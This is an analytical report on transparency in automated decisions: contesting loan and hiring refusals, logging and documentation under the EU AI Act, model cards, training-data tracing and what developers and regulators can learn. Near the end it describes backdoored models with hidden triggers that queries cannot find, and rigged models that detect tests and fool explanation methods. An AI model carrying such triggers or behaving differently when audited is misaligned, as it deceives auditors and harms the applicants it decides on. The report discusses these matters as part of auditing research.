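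Equally accurate models can give the same applicant different answers, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose a bank trains 100 such models, and 70 reject a loan applicant while 30 accept her. Either the 70 or the 30 are wrong, depending on whether she should get the loan, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

The bank has to train enough models for this to work. Suppose that half of all the equally good models would accept her. If the bank trains only two, they will agree half the time, which hides the conflict. The estimated conflict would average 25%, instead of the true 50%. Freiesleben and colleagues also want the bank to draw the models at random and without looking at the applicant's data, because otherwise it could choose models that agree with its decision.

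This evidence is weaker than they suggest. The 30% describes a model picked at random, but the applicant has already been refused by a particular one. If the refusal is right, that model is one of the 70 that are right. The disagreement shows that the outcome depended partly on chance, which is a good reason for someone to look at her file, but it doesn't show that she should get the loan. The cause of the disagreement also matters. If every model puts her very close to the threshold, she is a borderline case, and the bank has to draw the line somewhere. If some models put her far above it and others far below, the bank knows very little about her, and her complaint is much stronger.

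The bank may have wrong data about the applicant, such as an old job or the court record of someone else with the same name. If correcting the data changes the model's output, the bank will struggle to defend the refusal, since it would have to argue that its own model is unreliable. The applicant therefore needs to see the data the bank used, which depends on the bank's records, and to run the model on a limited number of corrected versions. A challenge based on wrong data is the strongest of the three kinds because she can prove the error without knowing statistics.

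**Neglected facts.** A model's output depends only on the facts it was built to use. A student flagged for cheating by a program can show her professor handwritten notes and early drafts, and a loan applicant might have a signed contract for a new job. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's 1947 principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. They also prove that, if the probabilities are right, considering more facts can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions.

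The proof simplifies what would happen at a bank. Applicants will submit only the facts that help them, and a loan officer can't calculate the exact probability that someone with a new job contract will repay. The bank can allow for this, but the outcome becomes a negotiation that favors people who argue well. Even then, the bank would wrongly refuse some applicants. For example, no evidence available today could show that an applicant will win the lottery next year and repay her loan.

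Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all this. Its right to express one's point of view would cover new facts, and the duty in recital 71 to correct inaccurate data would support access to the file. The CJEU's remark about different data producing different results also fits with letting applicants test corrected versions. The text gives much less support for a right to learn how 100 other models would have decided. Training them would be expensive, and access to the model could reveal business secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a company can't support people in contesting its decisions, it may be questionable whether it should automate them at all.

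### Justification instead of explanation

Górski also objects to technical explanations because methods such as SHAP and LIME were built for developers who want to improve a model. In earlier studies by Górski and others, lawyers didn't know how to interpret the output of such methods because they were used to facts, arguments and evidence. A company that sends a customer a list of weights may formally comply with the law while telling her nothing useful, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

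The alternative is a justification, which gives the reasons that support a conclusion. Philosophers distinguish these reasons from how someone arrived at the conclusion. A judge has to set out the facts and the law and show how the outcome follows from them, but she doesn't have to report how her brain reached it. If she relies on an expert witness, she can't just write that the expert decided. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should similarly tell the customer what data it used, why those data are relevant, and how the score fits into its decision.

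A justification can be much easier to contest than a list of weights. If the bank tells the applicant that it doesn't lend to people whose debts exceed 40% of their income, and that hers are 46%, she can check the 46% and argue about the rule. But the justification, like a language model's account of its own reasoning, can be true and still have nothing to do with why the bank refused her. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, supported by a set of logical rules because these models sometimes invent facts. The rules might prevent false statements about the customer, but they wouldn't ensure that the justification gives the real reason for the refusal.

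The comparison with judges leaves out that an appeal court can overturn a ruling if the judge's reasons don't support it. A bank's justification helps an applicant in the same way only if the bank commits to it, so that an applicant whose debts turn out to be 36% of her income gets the loan. Otherwise, the bank can correct the letter and refuse her again. Replacing explanations with justifications would also conflict with the CJEU's ruling, which requires companies to describe the principles they *actually applied*. An applicant is better off with both the real cause of the decision and a reason why that cause is acceptable.

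### Explanations as grounds for a review

Huang and Grote offer the best defence of explanations as a first step. They require an explanation to provide only enough evidence to make someone review a decision, not enough to overturn it. By this standard, an explanation is useful if it shows a serious possibility of error, even if the applicant can't yet prove one.

Discrimination is the clearest case in which a counterfactual explanation helps someone contest a decision. Suppose a job applicant learns that he would have got an interview if he had been white and everything else had stayed the same. He doesn't need to show that he was the best candidate, because the counterfactual alone is a strong reason to review the decision. This is true even if it isn't the smallest change that would have helped him, and even if one more year of experience would also have been enough. Freiesleben and colleagues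 set such ethical complaints aside, so their objections to counterfactuals don't apply here.

Getting the right counterfactual is difficult. A model might reject a woman who isn't white and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Someone who tested each fact separately would miss this. With three yes-or-no facts that the model shouldn't use, there are seven combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023. An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to send can also pick harmless ones, such as "you would have got the job with a PhD".

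Huang and Grote therefore want applicants to choose the questions themselves and to be able to ask several, because applicants know things about their own lives that the company doesn't. In one of their examples, a model predicts that a man has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain little iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual about his diet is true of the model, but he can see that the usual pattern probably doesn't apply to him because he knows about his illness.

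Many applicants won't know what to ask. Someone may know her medical history well without realising that it affected her personality test result. Companies would also have to limit the number of questions, because with enough answers people could reconstruct the model or learn private information from it. Huang and Grote suggest that caseworkers who know the law and the model could help people use their few questions well.

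They also concede that counterfactuals are a poor way to find wrong data. If a bank refuses an applicant a mortgage because it has recorded her debts incorrectly, a counterfactual about debts might reveal the mistake, but one about the length of her employment wouldn't. It is much simpler for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

The lower standard still has to be strict enough to limit who can demand a review. If any oddity near an applicant's case triggered one, almost everyone could demand it, since nearly all models have errors somewhere. A counterfactual that changes only a forbidden fact, or that contradicts what the applicant knows about her own finances, is much more specific. The right to a review also helps little if the loan officer looks at the same score and file and has no authority to depart from them, because the applicant will get the same answer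 again.

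## Traceability and what records can show

Traceability means keeping the records that a reviewer would need to find a mistake in a refusal. An organisation can have either traceability or explainability without the other.

If the bank stores its network's 12,100 weights and the details it held on each applicant, an auditor can rerun a refused application years later and get the same score. She still won't know why those details led to that score. If a clerk instead refuses someone under the written rule about missed payments and then loses the file, the bank can explain the refusal in one sentence, but it can't show that the applicant missed a payment.

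### The recorder called a black box

To most people, a black box is the device that investigators recover after a plane crash. This is nearly the opposite of an opaque model, because its purpose is to let someone find out what happened. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in the Royal Air Force used the term informally for navigational instruments in the late 1940s. The term later covered any apparatus in a sealed container, and since the mid-1960s it has mostly meant the flight data recorder. Modern recorders store more than 1,000 kinds of measurement.

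Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. A draft standard from 2022 describes one for robots that deal directly with people. It stores what the sensors picked up, what the control system told each motor to do, what the motor actually did, and what the robot decided, all with the date and time. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour.

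The draft has a field for each decision and the reason for it, but the field is optional, like nearly all the operational ones. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicted that a record of a robot's ethical reasoning would let investigators discover exactly why it made a wrong decision. That is realistic if the robot reasons with explicit rules. If a neural network makes the decision, investigators could have a record of every neuron's output and still be as unable to explain the decision as the bank's engineers were.

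An aircraft recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's as little as 30 seconds, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020). This is enough for crashes, which people notice at once, but someone wrongly rejected by a hiring program may not suspect anything for months.

### Reconstructing one refused job application

Suppose a logistics company uses recruitment software made by another firm. A candidate uploads her CV as a PDF, and a program extracts facts from it, such as her years of experience. A language model hosted by a third company rates her cover letter. A neural network turns the facts and the rating into a score of 0.58. The logistics company interviews people who score at least 0.60, so the software proposes a rejection, and a recruiter confirms it.

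To reconstruct this decision later, an investigator would need six kinds of record:

| Record | In this case | What it is needed to find out | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input as received | The PDF and the facts extracted from it | Whether the network scored her real details | Employer and software firm |
| Model versions | Version 4.2 of the network, and the version of the language model | Which models to run again | Software firm and language model company |
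| Settings | The instructions to the language model and its degree of randomness | Whether a new run repeats the old conditions | Software firm |
| Score and threshold | 0.58 against 0.60 | How close she came, and who set the threshold | Software firm and employer |
| Human steps | Who confirmed the refusal, when, and what they had seen | Whether anyone considered her application | Employer |
| Data lineage | The source and version of the training data | What the network learned to predict | Software firm |

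The investigator first runs version 4.2 on the stored facts and rating and gets 0.58 again. Then she compares the facts with the PDF. The CV has two columns, and the program missed a five-year job in the second one, so the network scored the candidate on two years of experience instead of seven. With the correct number, the score is 0.66. The candidate can now prove that the data about her were wrong, which is the strongest kind of challenge. If the software firm had kept only the extracted facts, the replay would have seemed to confirm the refusal.

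The other records show different problems. The threshold was 0.55 until the day before she applied, when a manager raised it because too many people were getting interviews. The recruiter can't have read the applications, because she confirmed 140 refusals in four minutes, less than two seconds each. The training data consist of the company's own hiring decisions from 2018 to 2023, so the network learned to predict whom recruiters would choose, not who would do the job well.

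The investigator can't tell from these records why five more years of experience are worth 0.08, or which patterns the network learned from the old hiring decisions. She would need methods for explaining models to find that out, but the records at least let her apply those methods to the right model and input.

Records of human review are easy to neglect. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would be a record of who the reviewer is, what authority she has to decide, what should make her intervene and whom she can turn to.

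### What the AI Act requires companies to keep

The Act has separate duties for documentation, which describes a system in general, and logs, which record events while it runs. Both duties will apply to hiring systems from December 2027.

The European Commission's *Article 11* requires providers to write technical documentation before a high-risk system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, and the 2026 amendments extended this option to somewhat larger "small mid-caps". The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the documentation's contents, including the system's version, its general logic, the origin, labelling and cleaning of the training data, any ready-made models the provider built on, signed test reports, and later changes. Providers must keep this documentation for ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's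 *Article 18*.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after its release, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The article doesn't list helping a rejected person contest a decision as a purpose of the logs.

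The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. There is no such list for a hiring system, so, as aai-institute's *Record-keeping* notes, providers have to work out what to record from the system's purpose and their own risk assessment.

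Providers must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, under Article 19 as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers the same duty. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. If a job candidate complains after seven months, the authorities may therefore still be able to read how the software firm designed the system, but the record of what it did with her CV may no longer exist. She could argue that six months was too short for a hiring system, but the log could not be recovered even if she won.

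Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers the technical side of logging, and the European standard EN 18229-1 builds on it and connects it to the Act. In June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 was a final draft and EN 18229-1 was out for comment. By October, the only harmonised standard for the Act that had appeared was one on quality management, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). An older ISO/IEC catalogue entry (2025) gave June 2027 as the publication date for ISO/IEC 24970. If that date still holds, providers will have less than six months to use the standard before the duties start.

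The drafts focus on failures. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the international draft asks for error codes, their severity, failed operations and attempts at recovery, as well as the time and component involved. An error log would have missed the misread CV, because two years of experience is a plausible number and the program produced no error message. The European draft is broader, since the contents page of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) also lists events that help people analyse risks to fundamental rights. Whether an ordinary refusal counts as such an event will probably depend on the provider's risk assessment.

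### Datasheets and model cards

Researchers had called for this kind of documentation years before the law required it. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for data sets, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet describes who collected the data, how, and why. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed model cards, which describe a model's intended use, test results and limitations. A similar format for data, called data cards, followed in 2022, according to *MetaGAI* (2026).

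Model cards have become common, though many are short. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) found that 42.8% of models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, had a card, and that these models received 90.5% of all downloads. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67% of models. Half of the cards were no longer than about 240 words.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight foundation models in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 75.2% of the models had some safety information. The 75.2% figure is generous, because the analysis searched for keywords and many cards contain only a general warning, such as that the model may produce harmful content. They rarely describe how anyone tested for this.

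Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a program to turn public information about 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads, into standard inventories, like lists of ingredients. The fields that identify the model were always complete, but information on limitations, responsible use and environmental impact was often missing or weak. Some of this information may exist in a form the program couldn't extract, but a company checking its suppliers automatically would have the same difficulty.

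It's unclear whether popularity leads to better documentation. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found that 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded data sets had fully completed cards, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. Chae and colleagues found no relationship between downloads and the depth of documentation, but they compared only very popular models, so the two results are compatible. Among those models, the developer mattered much more than downloads. For example, cards from Meta and Google used more safety-related terms than those for Alibaba's Qwen models.

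The most serious gap in traceability is the origin of the models. Developers often train a new model on text generated by another model, or on another model's judgements of the new model's answers. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose this in a standard way. If the recruitment firm built on such a model, it could document its own work fully and still not know where some of the model's behaviour came from.

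### Tracing an output to the training data

Even complete data lineage shows only which data a model learned from, not which examples mattered for a particular output. To investigate that, researchers mainly either estimate how the output would have changed if a given example had been left out of training, or search the training data for the same words as the output.

The first uses influence functions, an older statistical tool that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017. If a model trained on n examples, removing the example z changes its output f for an input x by approximately

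Δf(x) ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) measures how the loss on the example changes with a small change in each weight, and ∇f(x) measures the same for the output. H is the curvature of the average loss, meaning how quickly its slopes change as the weights change.

For example, a model with a single weight w might predict the same job performance, w, for every candidate. If it is trained on five past employees rated 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8, its best prediction is their average, 4. With a loss of ½(rating − w)², the slope for the employee rated 8 is −4, while H and ∇f are both 1. The formula gives a change of −4/5, so the estimated prediction without this employee is 3.2. The true answer is 3, the average of the other four. With thousands of employees, the gap would almost disappear.

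The estimate is much less reliable for neural networks. The formula assumes that training ended at a single lowest point of the loss, which is rarely true. H also gets very large, with about 146 million entries for the bank's small network, and researchers have to approximate it for a language model. In 2020 Samyadeep Basu and colleagues found that influence estimates for deep networks were often inaccurate. Juhan Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that these estimates measure something else, roughly how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it to fit the example less well while keeping it close to its present state.

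An influence score is therefore a good way to find suspicious examples, but it doesn't prove that one of them caused an output. Proving that would require training the model several times with the example and several times without it, because the starting weights also affect the result. The recruitment firm could do this with its small network, but it would be too expensive for anyone to do with a large language model.

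The second approach searches the training data directly, so it needs no estimate. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the trillions of tokens used to train the institute's OLMo language models for passages that match a model's answer word for word. It picks out long and unusual matches and shows the documents they come from, usually within seconds. This is possible because the institute publishes its training data, which most developers don't.

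A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model got them from that document, and the developers warn users not to assume this. Suppose the language model wrote of the candidate's letter that "frequent job changes suggest a lack of commitment". OLMoTrace might find this sentence on a dozen career advice pages, but the model could have produced it even if any one of them had been missing from its training data. A failed search proves even less, because a model can learn an idea from texts that express it in other words. When Anthropic researchers applied influence functions to language models in 2023, the texts that most influenced the larger models' answers were often related to them in theme rather than wording.

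Text matching can't help with the score of 0.58 either, as there is no text to match.

### Decisions that pass through several companies

None of the three companies in the table of records for the job application has all the records. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, published in November 2026, describes this as a general problem. The organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies that connect their software to an outside AI service often log what they sent and what came back, but not the model version, instructions, retrieved documents or thresholds. The service may also replace its model at any time, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

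The AI Act requires the employer and the recruitment firm to keep the logs they control, but this duty doesn't cover the company that hosts the language model, which is neither the deployer nor the provider of the hiring system. Article 25 partly addresses this gap by requiring a provider to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs. An employer would be wise to ask for a similar agreement when it buys the software, because after a complaint the other companies have little reason to hand over evidence that may count against them.

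### Varying outputs and thousands of steps

A replay is convincing when the same input always gives the same output. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the cover letter might get 6 out of 10 in one run and 7 in the next. Outputs can still vary with the randomness switched off, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions can slightly change the sum. On a busy server, that order can depend on how many other requests arrive at the same time. In 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same question to an open Qwen model 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. After the company fixed the order of the calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

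The software firm therefore has to store the rating itself as well as the means of producing it again, since only the original log can show which rating the candidate received. Repeated runs can still show whether chance affected the outcome. If the letter gets 7 or more in 40 of 100 new runs, and a 7 would have put the candidate over the threshold, her rejection was partly bad luck.

Reconstruction is harder still with AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, using other programs and sometimes passing work to other agents. If a group of agents took 5,000 steps to fill a vacancy, a person who spent a minute on each step would need about 83 hours to read the log. A complete log, like the published weights of a large network, can be public without anyone understanding it. A summary by a language model would help, but someone would have to check it.

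Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose recording the whole chain from data to action, with an entry each time one agent hands over to another. A record of 40 handovers is much easier to read than one of 5,000 steps, and it shows which agent passed on a wrong number, though not always how the number became wrong. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people work with AI, many serious failures come from confusion about who was supposed to do or check something, which a log of inputs, outputs and program calls doesn't capture.

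Agents also act on information that changes. If an agent read the candidate's personal website in March and she rewrote it in June, nobody can repeat that step unless the log contains a copy of the old page.

### The privacy cost

That copy is also personal data, which the company might otherwise never have stored. The records that would help the candidate contain her CV, her letter, a judgement about her and perhaps details of her health or family. The company would have to keep the same records for everyone else it rejected, most of whom will never complain. A thief or a curious employee could read them all. The problem is worse for robots in people's homes, because the optional fields in Winfield and colleagues' draft include sound recordings and camera images.

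European data protection law lets organisations keep personal data only as long as they need it, and this law takes precedence over the AI Act's retention periods. Under the international draft standard, according to VDE, companies should similarly keep logs long term only if they need them for legal or regulatory purposes, record users' identities only where privacy permits, and limit who can read or delete the logs.

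A company can reduce the cost by storing a fingerprint of the CV instead of the CV itself. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different code. If the candidate later supplies her own copy and the codes match, both sides know the software received that file. Running the old version of the extraction program on it would then expose the missing job. But a fingerprint doesn't hide a short entry such as "2 years", because anyone can compute the codes for every likely number and see which one matches. It also doesn't let the candidate find out whether the company treated similar people better, because she would need the other applicants' details.

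The recruiter has an interest in privacy too, because the log that shows she made 140 refusals in four minutes also lets her employer time everything else she does.

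## What users, the public and regulators are told

Communication, the third part of the transparency requirement, means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, what it can do and where it fails. Logs don't help a job candidate who doesn't know that software scored her. European law requires different information for people who chat with a program, companies that use it and authorities that supervise it. The general public mostly learns what developers choose to publish.

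### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Since 2 August 2026, providers of chatbots, voice assistants and similar systems in the EU have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Article 50*, the current text of the rule, makes an exception where this is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. In guidelines published in July, the Commission interpreted this exception narrowly. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the exception can cover a coding assistant for professional programmers, but it is harder to apply to a product that children might use. A notice buried in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and an AI agent must also disclose whom it is acting for.

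The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* limits the duty to disclose that a system is AI to systems that communicate with people directly and are built for a genuine two-way exchange. Systems that work in the background are excluded. Customers must therefore be told that a bank's chatbot is a machine, but Article 50 doesn't require the bank to mention the network that scores their loan applications. From December 2027, Article 26 will require deployers of listed high-risk systems to tell people when such a system makes or helps make a decision about them. Until then, applicants must rely mostly on data protection law, which requires notice of solely automated decisions.

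Article 50 also covers less than the expert group's 2019 guidelines, which recommended telling users about a system's limits. A chatbot that gets a fifth of its answers wrong complies with Article 50 as long as users know it is an AI.

Deployers must also tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by their biometric data, for example when a shop camera estimates customers' ages. Under the Commission's answers, they don't have to say what the system is for. Paul, Weiss points out that giving notice doesn't make such a system lawful.

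### Marking what a model has made

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark the content their systems generate in a way that machines can read. Deployers must add a label that people can see or hear, but only to deepfakes and to text that informs the public about matters of public interest. Such text needs no label if a competent person has reviewed its substance, not just its spelling, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

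No single technique for marking AI-generated content meets the legal standard, so a voluntary code calls for providers to use at least two, such as signed metadata and an invisible watermark. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July. One technique is enough for ordinary text because it can't carry metadata, and the code exempts texts of under 200 tokens from watermarking.

Short texts are hard to watermark because human writing is more likely to match the watermark's pattern by chance when there are few tokens. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described in 2023, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into two halves before each token, and the model slightly favours one of them. In 200 tokens written by a human who doesn't know the rule, about 100 will come from the favoured half, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) ≈ 7. A text with 140 such tokens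 is 5.7 standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million texts. In a text of 20 tokens, the same share is 14, and about 6% of human texts would reach it.

A user can weaken this kind of watermark by rewriting the text, so a missing mark is poor evidence that a person wrote it. The code also requires providers to offer a detector, which in principle must be free. Until February 2027, when the detectors have to work together, a journalist checking a suspicious article may have to try each provider's detector.

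### Instructions for the companies that use a system

Article 13 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give users, such as recruiters who work with hiring software, instructions for use. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm, the data it needs, and how to interpret and supervise its output. This requirement will apply to hiring and credit scoring from December 2027.

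Good instructions could have prevented the mistake with the two-column CV, even if no one understood the network. If the software firm knew that its program sometimes missed the second column, it should have warned the employer in the instructions, and the recruiter could then have checked such CVs by hand.

A single accuracy figure is much less useful. Suppose the software is right about 95% of 9,000 candidates with ordinary careers and 45% of 1,000 candidates who took long breaks. It is right about 90% overall, and a recruiter who knows only this number will trust the software even on candidates with long breaks, where it is wrong more often than right. Article 13 requires figures for specific groups only "when appropriate", and information that helps to explain the output only "where applicable", so providers will have some room to decide when these conditions are met.

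The instructions also have to be both concise and complete. These aims conflict, and the Act doesn't settle which should give way.

### What explanations do to the people who read them

The case for telling people more about a model assumes that they will then use it better. Experiments mostly haven't found this.

In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published a series of experiments with about 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a formula that multiplied facts about each apartment by weights and added up the results. Some participants saw a formula that used two facts and others saw one that used eight, with the weights either visible or hidden (a black box). Participants first guessed what the formula would predict, then saw its prediction and gave a final estimate of the price.

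People who saw the weights of the two-fact formula were better at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow the model more closely when it was right, and people who could see a model's weights were worse at correcting it when it was badly wrong. In one test, the model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. The researchers suspected the extra information on the screen distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms.

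This counts against the argument that readable models let people catch errors, because a formula with two weights is about as readable as a model can be. Doctors did catch the dangerous asthma rule in the pneumonia model, but they were experts studying the model before anyone used it. The participants were online workers making a quick series of estimates, which is probably closer to how a busy recruiter works.

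Gagan Bansal and colleagues, also in 2021, asked people to judge whether reviews of beer and books were positive and to answer questions from a law school entrance test. An AI about as accurate as the participants gave them advice, with or without an explanation. People who got advice did better than people or the AI working alone, but explanations did not improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

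Later studies had similar results. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference. The 2026 comparison of Shapley methods, which covered 3,735 case reviews, also found no reliable benefit from explanations.

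Language models make the problem worse because they can produce a fluent explanation for anything. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made participants rely more on a language model's answers, both correct and incorrect. In another 2025 study, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated how accurate language models' answers were, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

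In Kim's experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In Steyvers's, people were better at judging the answers when the wording reflected the model's internal confidence. People seem to benefit more from something they can check, or from an honest warning of uncertainty, than from a list of reasons.

The participants in these studies had little at stake and no private knowledge of the case, whereas a refused applicant knows her own income and debts and has a strong motive to look for mistakes. The results therefore apply better to recruiters and loan officers than to applicants.

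### What a short account leaves out

An explanation short enough to follow leaves out some of the reasons for a decision, sometimes including ones that changed the outcome. For example, an applicant might miss a lender's pass mark by 2 points, having lost 40 points across ten facts compared with the average successful applicant. The lender's letter names the four largest losses, of 10, 8, 7 and 6 points, which make up 31 of the 40. It leaves out six smaller losses totalling 9 points, including 3 points for a recent change of address, without which she would have passed.

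A lender turns down an applicant whose record wrongly says she has moved. The letter explaining the decision is true, names the biggest factors, and would be a good guide for someone who wanted to improve her score. But it gives the applicant no reason to look for the mistake, even though correcting it would have got her the loan.

The conflict between brevity and completeness is stronger for some methods than for others. Sovrano and colleagues scored ten explanation methods separately for completeness and for brevity, meaning how few facts they use. Anchors, which gives short if-then rules, got 5 out of 5 for brevity and 3 for completeness. Another method got 4 for both, so brevity doesn't always reduce completeness, but none of the ten got a 5 for completeness. Sovrano and colleagues also note that legal explanations may address an "average" customer. That makes them easier to write, but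 they then assume that what the file says about a customer, such as a house move, is correct.

The lender could send the short letter and let the applicant see all ten facts on request. Similarly, the EU's new labels for AI-generated content include an icon with a second layer of detail for anyone who wants it. This approach works only if the second layer is complete and the first makes clear that there is more.

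### What developers tell the public

Most people will never see the instructions for a hiring system, but they can read the reports, often called system cards, that developers publish when they release the large models behind chatbots. A typical card briefly describes the training data and then reports tests of the model's abilities, of whether it helps with dangerous tasks such as building weapons, and of how it behaves when it has a chance to deceive or cheat. Some cards now also estimate how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 times or more.

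These reports can be frank. Outsiders know that Google accidentally penalized its model's reasoning because Google disclosed it in one. But the developer chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, and readers usually can't repeat the tests on the version the developer used.

Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton compare companies' disclosures in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives one point for each of 100 kinds of information that a company makes public. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) presents the latest edition, from December 2025:

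| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The fall in the average score after 2024 overstates how much less open companies became. The researchers made several indicators stricter and added four companies that scored low: DeepSeek with 32, Alibaba with 26, and xAI and Midjourney with 14 each. Without these four, the average would have been about 50.

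Some companies did disclose less of what the Index measures, though. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while IBM's rose to a record 95. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to prepare a report for the Index, compared with 74% the year before. Google, OpenAI and four others got no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. As in earlier editions, training data was one of the weakest areas.

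Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported that xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduced those risks. Five of the largest developers ranked in the middle for transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little incentive to aim for a high one. The researchers present this only as a guess, though it fits the rankings.

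The Index measures how much companies disclose about their models, not how well anyone understands them. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored poorly even though anyone can download their models' weights, and IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean the company can explain why its model chose a particular word.

### Why a regulator may know less than the designer

Regulators can demand information that the public never gets, but they may still understand a system less well than the people who built it. They may lack access to the system, staff who can examine it, or a test that everyone accepts. More access doesn't help a regulator that has no staff to use it, and good staff with full access can still disagree without an agreed way to measure what they are looking for.

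How much access an authority needs depends on what it wants to know:

| What the authority wants to know | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Whether changing one fact changes a decision | The chance to send queries to the model |
| How often the model is wrong about a certain group | Queries, and the true outcomes for that group |
| Whether the model had already seen the test questions in training | The training data |
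| Whether a hidden trigger changes its behaviour | The weights, which may not be enough |
| When the company learned of a fault | Internal documents and interviews |

An authority can learn a lot about a model's common behaviour from queries alone. If the model fails in a share p of cases, the chance that n random tests find no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After about 3,000 tests without a failure, the authority can be 95% confident that the model fails in fewer than one case in 1,000. This holds only if the test cases resemble real ones and the model, unlike the rigged models that fooled LIME and SHAP, can't detect tests and respond differently to them.

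Queries are nearly useless for finding behavior that someone has deliberately hidden in a model. A dishonest programmer could make a loan model approve anyone whose application contains a certain 12-letter code. There are 26¹² possible codes, about 95 million billion, so an authority that tried a million a second could need about 3,000 years to find the right one. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that someone can plant a trigger that no feasible number of queries will reveal, assuming that standard digital signatures are secure. They also proved, under a further assumption, that in certain simple kinds of network a trigger can be hidden even from an inspector who has the weights.

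In less extreme cases, having the model's weights helps auditors a great deal. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous audits require more than querying the model. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input affect the output most, and find failures much faster than by guessing. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether it regains a dangerous skill that the developer reports having removed.

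The AI Act gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce most of it, access to a high-risk system's documentation and data sets. They can get the source code only if they need it to check compliance and other methods have not been enough. For a neural network, the source code may reveal little, since what the network learned is in its parameters, or weights. The Act does mention a trained model's parameters in its rules for the outside bodies that certify some products.

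Some tests need no access to a model's internals. In 1978, American agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring: a group's selection rate raises concern if it is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer interviews 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women, the ratio is 0.7 and the employer has to explain the gap. The rule is crude, but an inspector can apply it in a minute and both sides can check the result. There is no comparable test for how dangerous a language model is.

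### METR's assessment of Anthropic

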